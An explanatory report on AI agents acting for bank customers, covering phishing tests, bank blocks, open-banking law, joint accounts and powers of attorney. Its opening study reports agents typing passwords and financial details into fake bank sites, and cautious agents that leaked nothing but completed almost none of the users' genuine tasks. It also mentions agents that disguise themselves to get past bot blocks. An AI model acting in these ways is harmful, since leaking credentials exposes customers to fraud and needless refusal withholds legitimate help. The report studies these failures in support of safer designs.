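| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

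A seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked details in 76.7% of cases when told to log in. Agents that submitted the password usually also filled in a follow-up page that asked for identity and financial details.

Some of these leaks are less serious than others. When a site had the right address but no encryption, Ahmed and colleagues counted a login as a leak because somebody on the network could read the password. Claude Opus 4.8 logged in to 90.6% of these sites when told to, compared with 9.4% of those with a misspelled address. The eight warning signs were equally common, so its leak rate on the other seven was

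(8 × 31.2% − 90.6%) / 7 ≈ 23%.

That is still nearly one fake site in four. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better, but a bank can't choose which model its customers use.

When users asked for help with the inbox and told the agent to be careful, the five commercial models leaked in at most 3.1% of cases but completed at most 4.2% of the genuine tasks. Giving the agent the official address and telling it to compare worked better. GPT-5-mini's leak rate on login requests fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine requests. Agents still tended to compare only the address and overlook the missing encryption.

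Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could avoid the fake link and still do the user's real task through the official site. GPT-5-mini did this most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases. It leaked details in 10.4% and left the task undone without leaking in the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but completed none of the tasks.

Ordinary software can do the comparison that the models did unreliably. A password manager can fill in a password only when the site's address matches the stored one, and a browser can refuse unencrypted connections. With a token tied to the agent's key, the agent doesn't need the password, so it can't type it into a fake bank's login page.

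### Security, deposits and control

These results support the banks' argument that they should vet agents before admitting them. Wurster said Schwab wants control over authentication. Albu reported that Bank of America is also talking to agent providers about customers who can't trace money that an agent has moved.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle money to whichever account pays the most interest. 张 reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual profit after tax. 张 also reports that Federal Reserve officials privately support the blocks and think that questions of authority and liability may need legislation.

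A bank can worry about both fraud and losing deposits, so evidence of one motive doesn't disprove the other. It is more useful to ask what the bank would let an agent do if the agent met its security requirements. Suppose it would let the agent pay an electricity bill but never move savings to a rival bank. A thief would also try to transfer money to a new account, so the bank has good reason to ask the customer to confirm the transfer, but much less reason to refuse it once she has.

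*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that a customer who may do something in her own account should, under certain conditions, be able to use an automated proxy to do it. The proxy gets no rights that she lacks, she can withdraw its authority at any time, and the account remains hers. The paper describes the dispute as one about how she exercises her existing rights, not about whether outsiders may enter the bank's systems on their own behalf.

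An economic argument against giving the bank a free veto is the hold-up problem. Suppose software for a particular bank's customers would cost an agent company $6 million to build and would create $10 million in value. Once the company has spent the money, the bank can threaten to block the software. If they then agree to split the $10 million equally, the company receives $5 million and loses $1 million overall. A company that expects this won't build the software, although it would have created $4 million more than it cost.

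A right to use any agent would remove the bank's threat, but it would give the agent's maker too little reason to prevent mistakes that lead to fraud or overload the bank's systems, because the bank and other customers would bear some of the cost. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certification, under which a bank may block an agent that fails a verifiable standard for authorisation, security, record-keeping and the amount of traffic it generates, but can't refuse one that meets the standard just because it is automated.

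A mathematical model and simulations support this. The simulations illustrate how the model behaves, but they don't estimate what would happen at real banks. The model also favours control by the platform where protecting identity and preventing harm to third parties matter most, and a bank could reasonably say that this describes its business.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Zhang and Xu's proposed right doesn't cover agents that evade access controls or defeat tests meant to keep out bots, so it wouldn't protect an agent that disguised itself to get past a block. The two sides still disagree about who should set the certification standard. If each bank writes its own and judges who has met it, certification can become another way for banks to veto agents. An independent certifier would reduce that risk, but it would have to keep up with products that change every few months.

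### What US law settles so far

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of 2010, gives consumers a right to their own financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is rewriting the rule that implements it. In early August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's proposal before its release, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026).

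The main dispute is over fees for data access. *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB was moving to lift the existing ban on banks charging third parties for access to data. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that the proposal was still to come in mid-August, and that experts predicted either banks or financial technology companies would sue, depending on how it treated fees.

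Fees could affect security as well as profits. If a bank charges for its API and an agent can get the same data free with the customer's password, the agent's maker has a reason to use the password. But section 1033 concerns data, so it has more to do with whether Rosa's agent may read her transactions than with whether it may pay her bill.

Courts are considering whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into an account. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, finding it likely that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. A federal appeals court then put the order on hold. A preliminary ruling about a shop doesn't settle the law for banks, which have different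 duties to their customers. Lawyers expect banks' own blocks on agents to lead to litigation and to test consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### Four choices for a bank

A bank can block agents, tolerate them, offer them an approved connection or confine them to a separate account. It can also combine these options, for example by blocking password logins while offering an approved connection.

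Blocking agents is quick to introduce and gives customers a clear rule. It also stops agents that would have leaked a password or paid the wrong person. But it catches the agents that are easiest to recognise, so it favours those that imitate a person. A customer who depends on an agent, perhaps because she finds the bank's website hard to use, loses that help unless the bank offers the agent another way to access her account.

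Tolerating agents avoids turning customers away and costs nothing to build. A bank may do it unintentionally, if Ward is right about how little its systems would detect. The agent can then do anything the customer's login allows. A bank that tolerates agents should at least apply strict checks to payments and changes of contact details, whoever appears to be making them. Some banks also address the risk in their contract terms, which can make the customer responsible for an agent she has let in.

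An approved connection lets the bank fill in the missing fields. Mills reported that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, and that they already give it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Citi allows it through certain data-sharing providers. Read-only access prevents the agent from moving money, but the agent still sees private information. FDX points out that the agent may pass a customer's transactions to the company that runs its language model, which may have no agreement with the bank. A better design sends only what the model needs, such as a shop's category code.

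Payments need tighter limits. Ward noted that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money, and he expects consumer agents to need the same. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design an official connection for Meta's agents.

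The connection also has to work well for agents, whose data needs can change from task to task. The maker of a traditional budgeting app knows in advance what data it will need, but a personal assistant may help with budgeting one day and compare mortgages the next. FDX warns that if an API can't handle these changing requests, agents may go back to using passwords. The safer way for a bank to avoid this is to make small additional requests quick for the customer to approve. Granting everything at the start would recreate the broad access that tokens are meant to prevent.

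A separate account is a simpler way to limit the damage. American Banker reported that Robinhood, a US brokerage, keeps the money for a customer's agent in a separate account, lets the customer set firm spending limits and provides a button that shuts the agent off. If Rosa's bank did something similar and she put £100 in an account with no overdraft, the agent could lose at most £100 of her money, even if it misunderstood her, paid a fraudster or split the task among several helpers. It couldn't spend Ines's savings either, because they would be in an account it couldn't reach.

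This protection works only if the agent has its own credential, because a login that also opens Rosa's other accounts would give the agent access to them. Automatic top-ups also need a cap. If the bank refilled the account to £100 whenever the balance fell below £20, an agent could empty the joint account a little at a time. With at most one £100 top-up a month, the agent could lose no more than the original £100 plus twelve top-ups in a year, or £1,300.

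A separate account is less useful for tasks that involve the customer's whole finances. An agent that can see only the £100 in its own account can't tell Rosa whether she can afford a holiday. The bank could also give it read-only access to the joint account, using a different token for each account, and still let it make payments only from the separate one. If a £104 bill arrived, the agent would see that the joint account could cover the £4 shortfall, but it would have to ask Rosa to move the money.

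## Handling joint accounts

When Rosa lets an agent into the account she holds with Tom, the agent can read his transactions and spend his money. A bank can set separate rules for who may see the account's data, who may move its money, and who may give an agent access. For example, regulations published by New Zealand Legislation (2025) require a bank to let a customer approve someone to authorise data sharing without also approving that person to authorise payments. Agent access needs its own rule because an agent involves a company that Tom may never have heard of, and it can keep working after Rosa has forgotten about it.

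### "Either" and "all" instructions

The holders of a joint account agree with their bank whose authorisation is needed. Under an "either" instruction, any holder can act alone. Citizens Access, a US online bank, writes in its *Online and Mobile Banking Terms and Conditions* that "we may act on the oral, written or electronic instructions of any account owner". In Britain, Monzo also lets either holder make payments under its *Joint Account terms*. Under an "all" instruction, the bank acts only when every holder has agreed.

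An "either" clause can affect agents even if it doesn't mention them. If Rosa's agent logs in with her password, the bank can follow the agent's instructions without asking Tom, and he may not hear about it. Under Citizens Access's terms, notice to one owner binds all owners, so an email to Rosa about her agent would count as notice to Tom.

On an "all" account, Rosa's agent can prepare a payment but can't complete it. Official channels for outside apps differ in whether they support such payments. New Zealand's *Customer and Product Data (Designations for Banking and Other Deposit Taking) Regulations* (2025) let accredited companies make payments from accounts at five named banks, but exclude payments that need authorisation from two or more people. The open-finance standards explained in Nebras' guide *Multi-Authorization* support these payments, and the other authorisers act after the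 first has finished.

Payments NZ has proposed that an outside app's access to a joint account should follow the bank's own terms and the instruction already on the account. An agent would then have the same powers as the holder it serves. New Zealand's *Customer and Product Data Act 2025* allows finer rules, letting regulations require one, several or all of the holders to make a request. In the Act's example, either holder can act alone in some circumstances but both must act in others. A bank could do the same for agents, requiring one holder's approval for a small bill and both holders' approval for a large transfer.

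A dispute between joint holders can also change what each is allowed to do. Under Starling Bank's *Account Schedule JCA*, which sets the terms for joint current accounts, one holder can normally close the account alone, but needs the other's consent once someone has notified the bank of a dispute. Danske Bank warns that neither holder can withdraw money until a dispute is resolved. A token may therefore become too permissive within a day of the bank issuing it, which is another reason to check the holder's rights when each payment arrives.

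### Australia's three settings for sharing data

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people send their banking and energy data to accredited companies, such as budgeting apps. Its rules (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) give every joint account in the scheme one of three settings. Suppose Rosa and Tom banked in Australia and Rosa wanted to share their joint account's data.

| Setting | What the bank does when Rosa authorises sharing | Must the bank offer it? |
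|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval (the default) | Shares the data and treats Tom as having approved | Yes |
| Co-approval | Asks Tom to approve by a deadline, and shares nothing from the joint account unless he does | No |
| Non-disclosure | Refuses | Yes |

Under pre-approval, the bank has to notify Tom and give him an online dashboard. The dashboard shows what data is going to which company and when the sharing will end, and he can withdraw his approval there at any time. Holders can choose to receive these notices weekly or monthly, or not at all.

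Any holder can switch to a stricter data-sharing setting, and the bank then tells the others. Switching to a looser setting takes everyone's agreement. The bank asks the other holders to respond within a set period, and if anyone refuses or doesn't reply, the setting stays the same. The difference makes sense for private data because nobody can take back data that a company has already seen, while a holder who blocks sharing by mistake only stops another holder from using an app for a while.

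### What happens to sharing already under way

The Consumer Data Right's *Joint account implementation guide* (2025), written by the competition regulator, gives the example of a couple, Candice and Perry, who have a joint account with the co-approval setting. Candice also has her own savings account. She authorises an app, Go-Budget, to receive data from both accounts, and Perry approves the sharing from the joint one. Either of them can later stop the sharing, but the effect depends on who stops it.

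| Event | Joint account data | Candice's savings data |
|---|---|---|
| Candice withdraws her authorisation | Stops going to Go-Budget | Stops going to Go-Budget |
| Perry withdraws his approval | Stops going to Go-Budget but still goes to other companies they have approved | Continues |
| Perry switches to non-disclosure | Stops going to every company | Continues |

In the guide's example, Perry accidentally switches a joint account to non-disclosure. He can't undo this alone, so he proposes returning to co-approval, and the credit union emails Candice, the other account holder. If she agrees, the credit union must restart all sharing from the account that still has a current authorisation. A couple who loosen the setting for one app may restart sharing with several others. The dashboard will show this, but the provider doesn't have to send a notice about it.

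Moving from pre-approval to co-approval appears to affect only new requests, because the rules treat an approval given under pre-approval as lasting as long as the authorisation. To cut off an app that already receives data, Tom should also withdraw his approval for that app.

The provider has to tell the app when Candice withdraws her authorisation, but not when Perry withdraws his approval or changes the setting. An agent that relies on the data may therefore stop receiving it without notice. If it keeps advising Candice from last month's balance, she could overdraw the account, so it should tell her how old its figures are.

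### Who is eligible in banking and energy

A bank can share data from a joint account only if every holder is an adult with at least one open account there that they can use online. In one of the guide's scenarios, Anna and Betty have a joint account but Anna has never registered for online banking, so neither can share its data. In another, Sasha has no online access to the account she shares with Jamie but can use her own savings account at the same bank online, so either she or Jamie can share the joint account's data.

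Energy customers don't need online access to share their account data. For example, if Winnie and Edith have a joint energy account that only Edith can use online, either of them may share its data. Among other conditions, each holder must be an adult with an open account, and the account must use less than 5 gigawatt-hours a year, which is far more than any home uses.

Because of this difference, someone who isn't online has more protection at a bank than at an energy supplier. At the bank, Anna's lack of online access prevents Betty from sharing data. At the energy supplier, the default setting treats Winnie as having approved whatever Edith shares, and the supplier must provide online controls for stopping this but doesn't have to offer any other way. Some suppliers may also take instructions by phone. In the guide's example, Carlos rings his supplier and has a member of staff set non-disclosure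 on an account he holds with two other people. An AI agent answering that line should be able to do this too, but it needs to authenticate Carlos first because his instruction affects all three account holders.

### The dispute over the default

Australia first planned to require each holder of a joint account to opt in before anyone could share its data. Bright Law's *Consumer Data Right and joint accounts* explains the objection that a request started by one holder would stall if the other had never opted in. The government changed the model from July 2022 so that each holder could share data alone. Senator Hume's announcement, *New rules to support participation in Australia's Consumer Data Right*, described the change as a simplification that kept control and transparency for all holders.

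The Consumer Policy Research Centre, a non-profit organisation, opposed making pre-approval the default, which would let one account holder share data without asking the other. Its *Submission to "Consumer Data Right rules amendments (version 3) exposure draft"* (2021) argued that one holder should not decide for both, since the sharing could lead to a switch to a product that left both worse off. The government had said that pre-approval would help people experiencing domestic violence, who could share data without asking an abusive partner. The Centre replied that the abusive partner could use the same default, and the victim would only receive a notice.

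The Centre's earlier research shows why neither default is safe for everyone. For *Joint accounts & the Consumer Data Right*, Lewis spoke in August and September 2020 to 20 people at 13 organisations, including experts in family violence, elder abuse and financial hardship. They disagreed about whether both holders should have to approve each request to read data. Requiring both approvals could let a controlling partner refuse every request to show power over the other person, or harass them with a stream of requests. They agreed that both holders should have to approve if the scheme ever allowed outside companies to do more than read data, but warned that an abusive partner could still force or fake the second approval. These are experts' judgements about a scheme that was still new, so they don't show how often such abuse occurs.

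Pre-approval is easier to defend for reading than for paying, because Rosa can already see every transaction and could upload a bank statement to any app. Requiring both holders to approve payments is harder to fit with an "either" account, and it wouldn't stop an abusive holder from logging in and paying directly. But it would give Tom a say before a program gets ongoing power to spend his money, so it is more useful for standing permissions than for a single bill that Rosa has checked.

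### Exceptions for people at risk

An Australian provider isn't liable for departing from the joint-account rules if it considered this necessary to prevent physical, psychological or financial harm or abuse. In such cases, it can share data without the other holder's approval, leave the sharing off their dashboard, send no notice, or refuse to share at all. The Data Standards Body's *Authorisation to disclose joint account data* includes sample screens that let a vulnerable holder share joint data as if the account were theirs alone.

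Under the guide, a provider that refuses for this reason should return a generic error code, so that the app can't reveal why. A provider's agent needs the same restriction. An agent that can see a safety flag may mention it to an abusive holder who rings to ask why an app has stopped working. The safest design is to hide the flag from the agent and give it only the generic error.

These exceptions depend on the provider knowing about the danger. Lewis reports that many victims can't or won't disclose abuse, and that providers have fewer chances to notice it when customers deal with them online. Providers have even less to notice when a partner acts through an agent.

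Lewis's interviewees thought the greatest danger was that a victim would share data without realising that the abuser would be told. The scheme's standards now require the provider to warn an account holder before any action that may notify the other holders. But if Rosa's agent completes the screens for her, the agent receives the warning and she may never see it. An agent should therefore stop at this warning and show it to the person it serves.

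### Two agents with opposite instructions

The Australian rules so far cover only data. Parliament has passed a law that would let the scheme cover actions too, and Treasury's *Consumer Data Right* consultation on it listed payments, switching provider and changing an address as possibilities. *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights* (Harrison, 2026) reported in May that the minister had not yet designated any actions.

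The rules on data sharing settle conflicts between agents. If Rosa's agent authorises sharing and Tom's agent withdraws approval, the sharing stops. If Tom's agent sets non-disclosure, Rosa's agent can only propose a change. But it could do so every hour, and the bank would have to contact Tom each time. Lewis's interviewees feared this kind of harassment, and software makes it easy. The bank may not be allowed to limit these proposals, because the rules forbid providers from adding their own requirements to the process for changing settings. The exception for preventing harm could apply, but a clear limit on repeated proposals would be better.

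The data rules don't cover two agents with conflicting instructions about money. Suppose the joint account holds £500 and the couple also have joint savings. Rosa has told her agent to keep no more than £200 in the current account, and Tom has told his to keep at least £500 there. Her agent moves £300 to savings, his moves it back, and so on. If each acts once an hour, they make 48 transfers a day, totalling £14,400. Every transfer is valid on an "either" account, but a bill for more than £200 may fail if it is due while the £300 is in savings.

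A monthly limit of £1,000 for each agent would stop this loop after three transfers each, because a fourth would take the total to £1,200. If Rosa's agent moved first, it would reach its limit first, and the £500 would stay in the current account as Tom wanted. If Tom's agent had the lower limit, Rosa would get her way. Spending limits therefore end the loop, but the outcome depends arbitrarily on which agent reaches its limit first.

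The bank can detect the pattern because each transfer reverses the last one. It should pause both standing instructions and ask Rosa and Tom what they want. Freezing the whole account, as some banks do in a dispute between people, would be excessive here because it would also block payment of the electricity bill.

### One holder's agent and the other's transactions

Under pre-approval, Rosa can share the joint account's transactions, including Tom's, with the company behind her agent if that company is accredited. She can't share his name and contact details as a customer. New Zealand makes the same distinction, but its designated data includes up to two years of transactions and the parties to them. An agent can learn a lot about someone from where and when they shop. Lewis warns that budgeting tools can help a controlling partner by revealing patterns that are harder to see in a bank statement.

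Tom's notice will name the company, but the guide doesn't require it to state whether an AI agent will read the data. FDX raises the similar question of whether providers need to know when an agent is using a company's credentials. Tom needs to know too, because he is deciding whether to leave his approval in place. If Rosa shares her password instead, she bypasses the scheme and Tom gets neither a notice nor a dashboard.

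Withdrawing approval stops future sharing but doesn't recover the data the company already has. At the time of Lewis's research, Tom could not have chosen to have the old data deleted instead of having the details that identified him removed. A company that runs agents for joint holders could offer both of them this choice, even if the law doesn't require it.

### When software gives the second approval

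Co-approval assumes that two people will consider a request. Suppose Rosa's agent asks to share data from a joint account, and the bank emails Tom, the other holder, for approval. Tom's own agent manages his inbox, and it opens the link, logs in and approves. The bank's record then shows that both holders agreed, even if neither of them read the request.

The rules require the other holder's approval but don't specify whether software may give it on that holder's behalf. They also bar extra requirements when a holder responds to a proposal to loosen the setting, so a bank that checked whether the response came from a human might breach them. In October 2026, a consultation on stronger authentication opened on the Consumer Data Right website. Stronger authentication would make it harder for Rosa to pose as Tom and approve, but it wouldn't show whether Tom had made the decision himself if he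 had given his agent everything it needed to log in.

A second approval is valuable because a second person may notice something that the first missed. Suppose Rosa and Tom would each miss half of all bad requests, independently of each other. Together they would miss

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

If one agent answers for both holders and misses half of the bad requests, the couple will miss half of them too, the same as with a single approval. Two separate agents built on the same language model may do little better, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. An "all" instruction should therefore require each holder to confirm the decision personally, for example in the bank's app on their own phone. Either agent can still prepare the request and explain it.

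### One agent for the whole household

Rosa and Tom might share a household agent. If Tom has also connected his personal account, the agent can see information that Rosa can't. If she asks whether they can afford a holiday, the agent might answer that Tom has £3,000 put aside. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because Rosa uses Tom's access through the agent.

Combining their permissions into one grant would make this hard to prevent. The agent should hold a separate grant from each person and use only the grant of whoever is asking. If R is what Rosa may see and T is what Tom may see, then in a conversation with both of them it should reveal only what is in

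R ∩ T.

Both holders' sets include the joint account, but only Tom's includes his savings. Software should apply this rule before the data reaches the model, because a model that has read the £3,000 balance may reveal it indirectly by saying the holiday is affordable. The same rule applies in the Australian scheme. According to CDR Support, providers may tell one holder about sharing from the joint account but not about sharing from the other holder's own accounts.

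The agent also has to establish who is speaking. Recognising an account holder's voice on a shared kitchen speaker doesn't prove that the holder is asking, so the agent should discuss only joint matters there and send anything personal to the holder's own phone.

### A decision table for joint accounts

The table applies these rules to Rosa and Tom. Rosa or her agent starts each action unless otherwise noted. The recommended rule for payments is that both holders must agree to give an agent a standing power to pay, but either can end it. Australia uses the same asymmetry for data. Ending the agent's access should not end Rosa's own, or Tom could cut her off from her money.

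| Action | Whose approval | Who is notified | Who can stop it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share joint data under pre-approval | Rosa | Tom | Either holder | Australian rules |
| Share joint data under co-approval | Rosa and Tom | Tom when she asks; Rosa if he does not approve in time | Either holder | Australian rules |
| Share joint data under non-disclosure | Not possible until both agree to a looser setting | Tom, if she proposes one | Either holder, by not agreeing | Australian rules |
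| Choose a stricter setting | Either holder | The other holder | Nobody; reversing it takes both | Australian rules |
| Make one payment from an "either" account | Rosa | Both | Either holder, until the bank sends it | Account terms for approval; the rest recommended |
| Make one payment from an "all" account | Rosa and Tom, each confirming personally | Both | Either holder, by not confirming | Account terms for approval; the rest recommended |
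| Give an agent a standing power to pay | Rosa and Tom | Both | Either holder, at once | Recommended |
| Resume transfers after two agents conflict | Rosa and Tom | Both | Either holder | Recommended |
| Share data when a holder is at risk of abuse | The at-risk holder alone, if the provider considers it necessary | Nobody whose knowledge would create a danger | The at-risk holder or the provider | Australian exception |

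## Handling powers of attorney and other representatives

Rosa can spend from the joint account because she is one of its holders. Her mother Ines's savings are Ines's alone, and Rosa may use them only as Ines's attorney and for Ines's benefit. If Rosa wants her agent to pay Ines's care-home bill from those savings, the bank has to check what authority Ines gave Rosa as well as what authority Rosa gave the agent. The law is also unsettled on whether an attorney may let software act in her place.

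### What a power of attorney allows

In England and Wales, the usual document is a lasting power of attorney (LPA), which remains valid after the donor loses mental capacity (the ability to make a particular decision). One kind covers property and money, and the other covers health and welfare. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the donor must be at least 18 and have capacity when she signs. The LPA gives no authority until the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), a government body, has registered it.

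In the United States, each state has its own law on powers of attorney. The details vary because NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), written by a national body of lawyers, is only a model for states to adopt. The two systems differ on several points that a provider's software would need to handle correctly.

| Question | England and Wales | US Uniform Act |
|---|---|---|
| When can the attorney start? | On registration, unless the donor limits the power to when she lacks capacity | On signing, unless the document names a later date or event |
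| Does the power survive the donor's loss of capacity? | Yes | Yes, unless the document rules it out |
| When does divorce end a spouse's authority? | When the marriage ends, unless the document provides otherwise | When either spouse files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise |
| How do several attorneys act if the document doesn't specify? | Together | Each can act alone |
| Can the attorney delegate decisions? | Not usually, unless the donor authorised it | Only if the document expressly allows it |

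The account still belongs to the donor after she grants a power of attorney. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official guidance on the English law, advises attorneys to let the donor do as much as she can, and to act when she asks them to or can't make the decision herself, although a donor may choose to hand over everything. A bank may therefore receive valid instructions from both Ines and Rosa in the same week.

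A bank can't assume that a signed American power of attorney is already in force, because some take effect only when the donor becomes incapacitated. If the donor named nobody to decide when that has happened, a doctor can confirm it in writing. In a 2002 survey that NCCUSL cites, 23% of lawyers said their clients preferred powers that start later, and 61% said their clients preferred powers that start immediately.

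An attorney with an unrestricted power can do most banking, including operating accounts, paying bills and investing savings, but has less freedom to make gifts. Under English law, an attorney may make reasonable gifts on customary occasions, such as birthdays, and to charities the donor might have supported. Under the Uniform Act, an attorney needs express permission to make a gift or to change who will inherit an account.

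A power of attorney ends when the donor dies, and the donor can revoke it earlier if she has capacity. In England and Wales, the attorney's authority over the donor's money also ends if either of them becomes bankrupt, or if the attorney dies or loses capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the passage of time alone doesn't end a power, so a bank shouldn't reject a document just because it is old.

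### When there are two attorneys

Suppose Ines appointed both Rosa and Rosa's brother, and the document doesn't specify whether they must act together. In England and Wales, both must agree to every payment. In a state that has adopted the Uniform Act, Rosa can pay alone. If the bank's software applies the wrong default, it will either refuse payments that Rosa is allowed to make or accept payments that need her brother's agreement.

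An English donor can also combine the two arrangements. Ines might let either attorney pay bills but require both to agree before selling investments. Rosa's agent would then need her brother's approval to sell investments but not to pay bills, so a single "attorney" label on her login would not be enough to determine what the agent may do alone.

If Rosa and her brother are attorneys who must always act together, his death ends the whole power unless the document named a replacement for him. If they can act separately, Rosa can continue. Software that only deletes the brother's name would leave Rosa with access even when the power has ended.

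### Checking a power before accepting it

A provider in England and Wales has to verify both the lasting power of attorney (LPA) and the attorney. *Using the View an LPA service*, the government's guidance for companies, explains how to check the LPA online.

1. Rosa creates an access code in the OPG's online service and gives it to the bank. The code has 13 characters and begins with V.
2. The bank enters the code and Ines's surname.
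3. The service shows Ines's full name and the type of LPA. The bank checks that the name matches its customer and that the LPA covers money.
4. The bank enters its own name. The service records this with the date, so that Ines and any other attorneys can see who has looked.
5. The bank sees whether the LPA is still valid, who the attorneys are, how they must make decisions and what instructions Ines wrote.

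The online record is safer to rely on than the paper document, which shows only what was true at registration. If Ines has since removed an attorney, that person may still have the paper document.

A valid code doesn't prove that the caller is Rosa, so the bank still has to authenticate the caller with something stronger than the address and date of birth in the record.

Software can check whether an LPA is registered, but it can't reliably apply a donor's written instruction, such as "Rosa should speak to my sister before making large withdrawals". A language model could suggest account limits based on that sentence, but a member of staff should check them before the bank lets Rosa or her agent use the account. If the instruction is too vague to turn into a limit, the bank can require a person to review the withdrawals it might cover.

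The Uniform Act requires less checking by the provider. A bank may rely in good faith on a power that appears to have been signed before a notary, without investigating further. It may ask for the attorney's certification of facts under penalty of perjury, a translation, or a lawyer's opinion on a point of law. It has seven business days to accept the power or ask for one of these, and five more to accept after receiving what it asked for. It can't insist that the power be on its own form.

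A bank may still refuse if, for example, it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or has reported suspected abuse of the donor to the authorities. If it refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs. States can choose to apply these penalties only to powers on the standard statutory form.

If a bank's AI agent keeps telling an attorney to fill in the bank's own form, it could put the bank in breach of these rules. The software should record when the attorney first presented the power and pass the case to staff well before the deadline.

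The Act also protects a company that didn't know a power had ended. A company that works through employees doesn't count as knowing a fact if the employee handling the transaction didn't know it. The text, written in 2006, doesn't cover a transaction that an AI agent handles with no employee involved. Suppose Ines's letter revoking the power is in the bank's files, but the AI agent can't access them. The bank might argue that nobody handling the payment knew about the revocation, and Ines might argue that the bank did. The bank can avoid the dispute by having its payment software check for revocations.

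### Whether an attorney may hand the work to software

Ines chose Rosa because she trusts Rosa's judgement, and the law limits Rosa's ability to pass the role on. Under the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, attorneys must carry out their duties personally and usually can't let anyone else make decisions the donor appointed them to make. An LPA can name a replacement attorney, but it can't give Rosa the power to appoint one.

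There are exceptions for help and routine work. An English attorney may take expert advice. She may also have a limited power to delegate when necessary, or for specific tasks that the donor would not have expected her to do personally. This power doesn't usually cover decisions that require discretion. *California Probate Code § 4205* (1994) lets an attorney delegate "mechanical acts" to qualified persons, but the attorney remains responsible for how those persons use the authority. The Uniform Act lets an attorney hire accountants, investment managers and other advisers unless the document says otherwise.

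Other people who manage someone else's money face similar limits. According to *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, which asks whether trustees may delegate to AI, trust law historically resisted letting trustees hand over investment decisions. Some legislatures have been more permissive. For example, the Maine Legislature's *Use of agent by guardian or conservator* (2017) lets a guardian delegate a power if a prudent guardian could do so, and requires care in choosing the delegate. These rules cover different roles from Rosa's, so they are only analogies for her case.

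All these rules were written for human or corporate delegates, and one view is that software isn't a delegate. Powell explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent in the legal sense to be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The Uniform Act's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities, and doesn't mention software. On this view, Rosa's AI agent resembles a standing order, an instruction to a bank to make a regular payment, so Rosa hasn't delegated anything and the agent's payments are her own.

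The comparison works well for a fixed monthly bill, but less well when the agent has choices to make. With a standing order, a person chooses the payee, the amount and the date. *AI Agents are not ready* identifies the level of delegation as the new feature of AI agents, because the user sets a goal instead of directing each operation. It also notes that trainers, developers, hosts and tool providers all influence what the agent does. Companies Ines never chose may therefore influence some of the decisions about her money.

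One of those companies might count as a delegate, because a company is a legal person even if its software isn't. If Rosa pays a firm whose AI agent chooses Ines's investments, she has arguably hired an investment manager. The Uniform Act generally allows that, but in England and Wales Ines would need to have authorised it clearly in the LPA.

Even if the law treats the agent as a tool, Rosa may still not have done her job. If she tells it to "invest Mum's savings sensibly" and never looks at what it chose, she hasn't made the decision personally.

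The tool view may even leave Rosa with more responsibility. Under the Uniform Act, an attorney who delegates properly isn't liable for the delegate's mistakes if she took care in choosing and monitoring that person. If the AI agent is only a tool, Rosa has no delegate, so this protection wouldn't apply and a court would judge the agent's payments as her own acts.

No court or statute has settled which view is right for an attorney who uses an AI agent. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing law, such as agency law and product liability, and not to treat AI agents as legal persons. The English guidance is unlikely to help. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the main Code dates from 2007 and has never been updated, and the government didn't take forward a draft it consulted on in 2022.

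Until the law is clearer, it is safest for Rosa to make every decision that needs judgement and leave the routine work to the agent. This fits both views, because routine tasks are the easiest to defend even if the agent counts as a delegate.

| Task involving Ines's savings | What the agent may do | What Rosa should do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping accounts | Record and sort transactions | Check the records |
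| Paying the care home each month | Pay this care home up to a set amount | Choose the care home and set the limit |
| Dealing with an unexpected price rise | Ask the care home for an explanation | Decide whether to pay |
| Investing savings | Gather information and compare products | Choose the investment |
| Giving a birthday present | Remind Rosa of the date and past gifts | Decide whether to give it and how much to spend |
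| Bringing in another agent | Ask Rosa | Decide whether the second agent may see or use the account |

Even using the agent to keep accounts carries some risk, because English attorneys must normally keep the donor's affairs confidential. If the agent sends Ines's bank statements to the company that runs its language model, Rosa may be disclosing them without good reason.

A donor making a new power can reduce the uncertainty by stating whether the attorney may use AI agents and for which tasks. For an existing power, the bank has to set its own policy. Under the Uniform Act, a bank doesn't have to accept a power for a transaction it wouldn't have to carry out for the donor in the same circumstances. A bank that bars all outside AI agents therefore has a good argument for barring Rosa's, but not for refusing Rosa herself.

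### Lighter arrangements for sharing data

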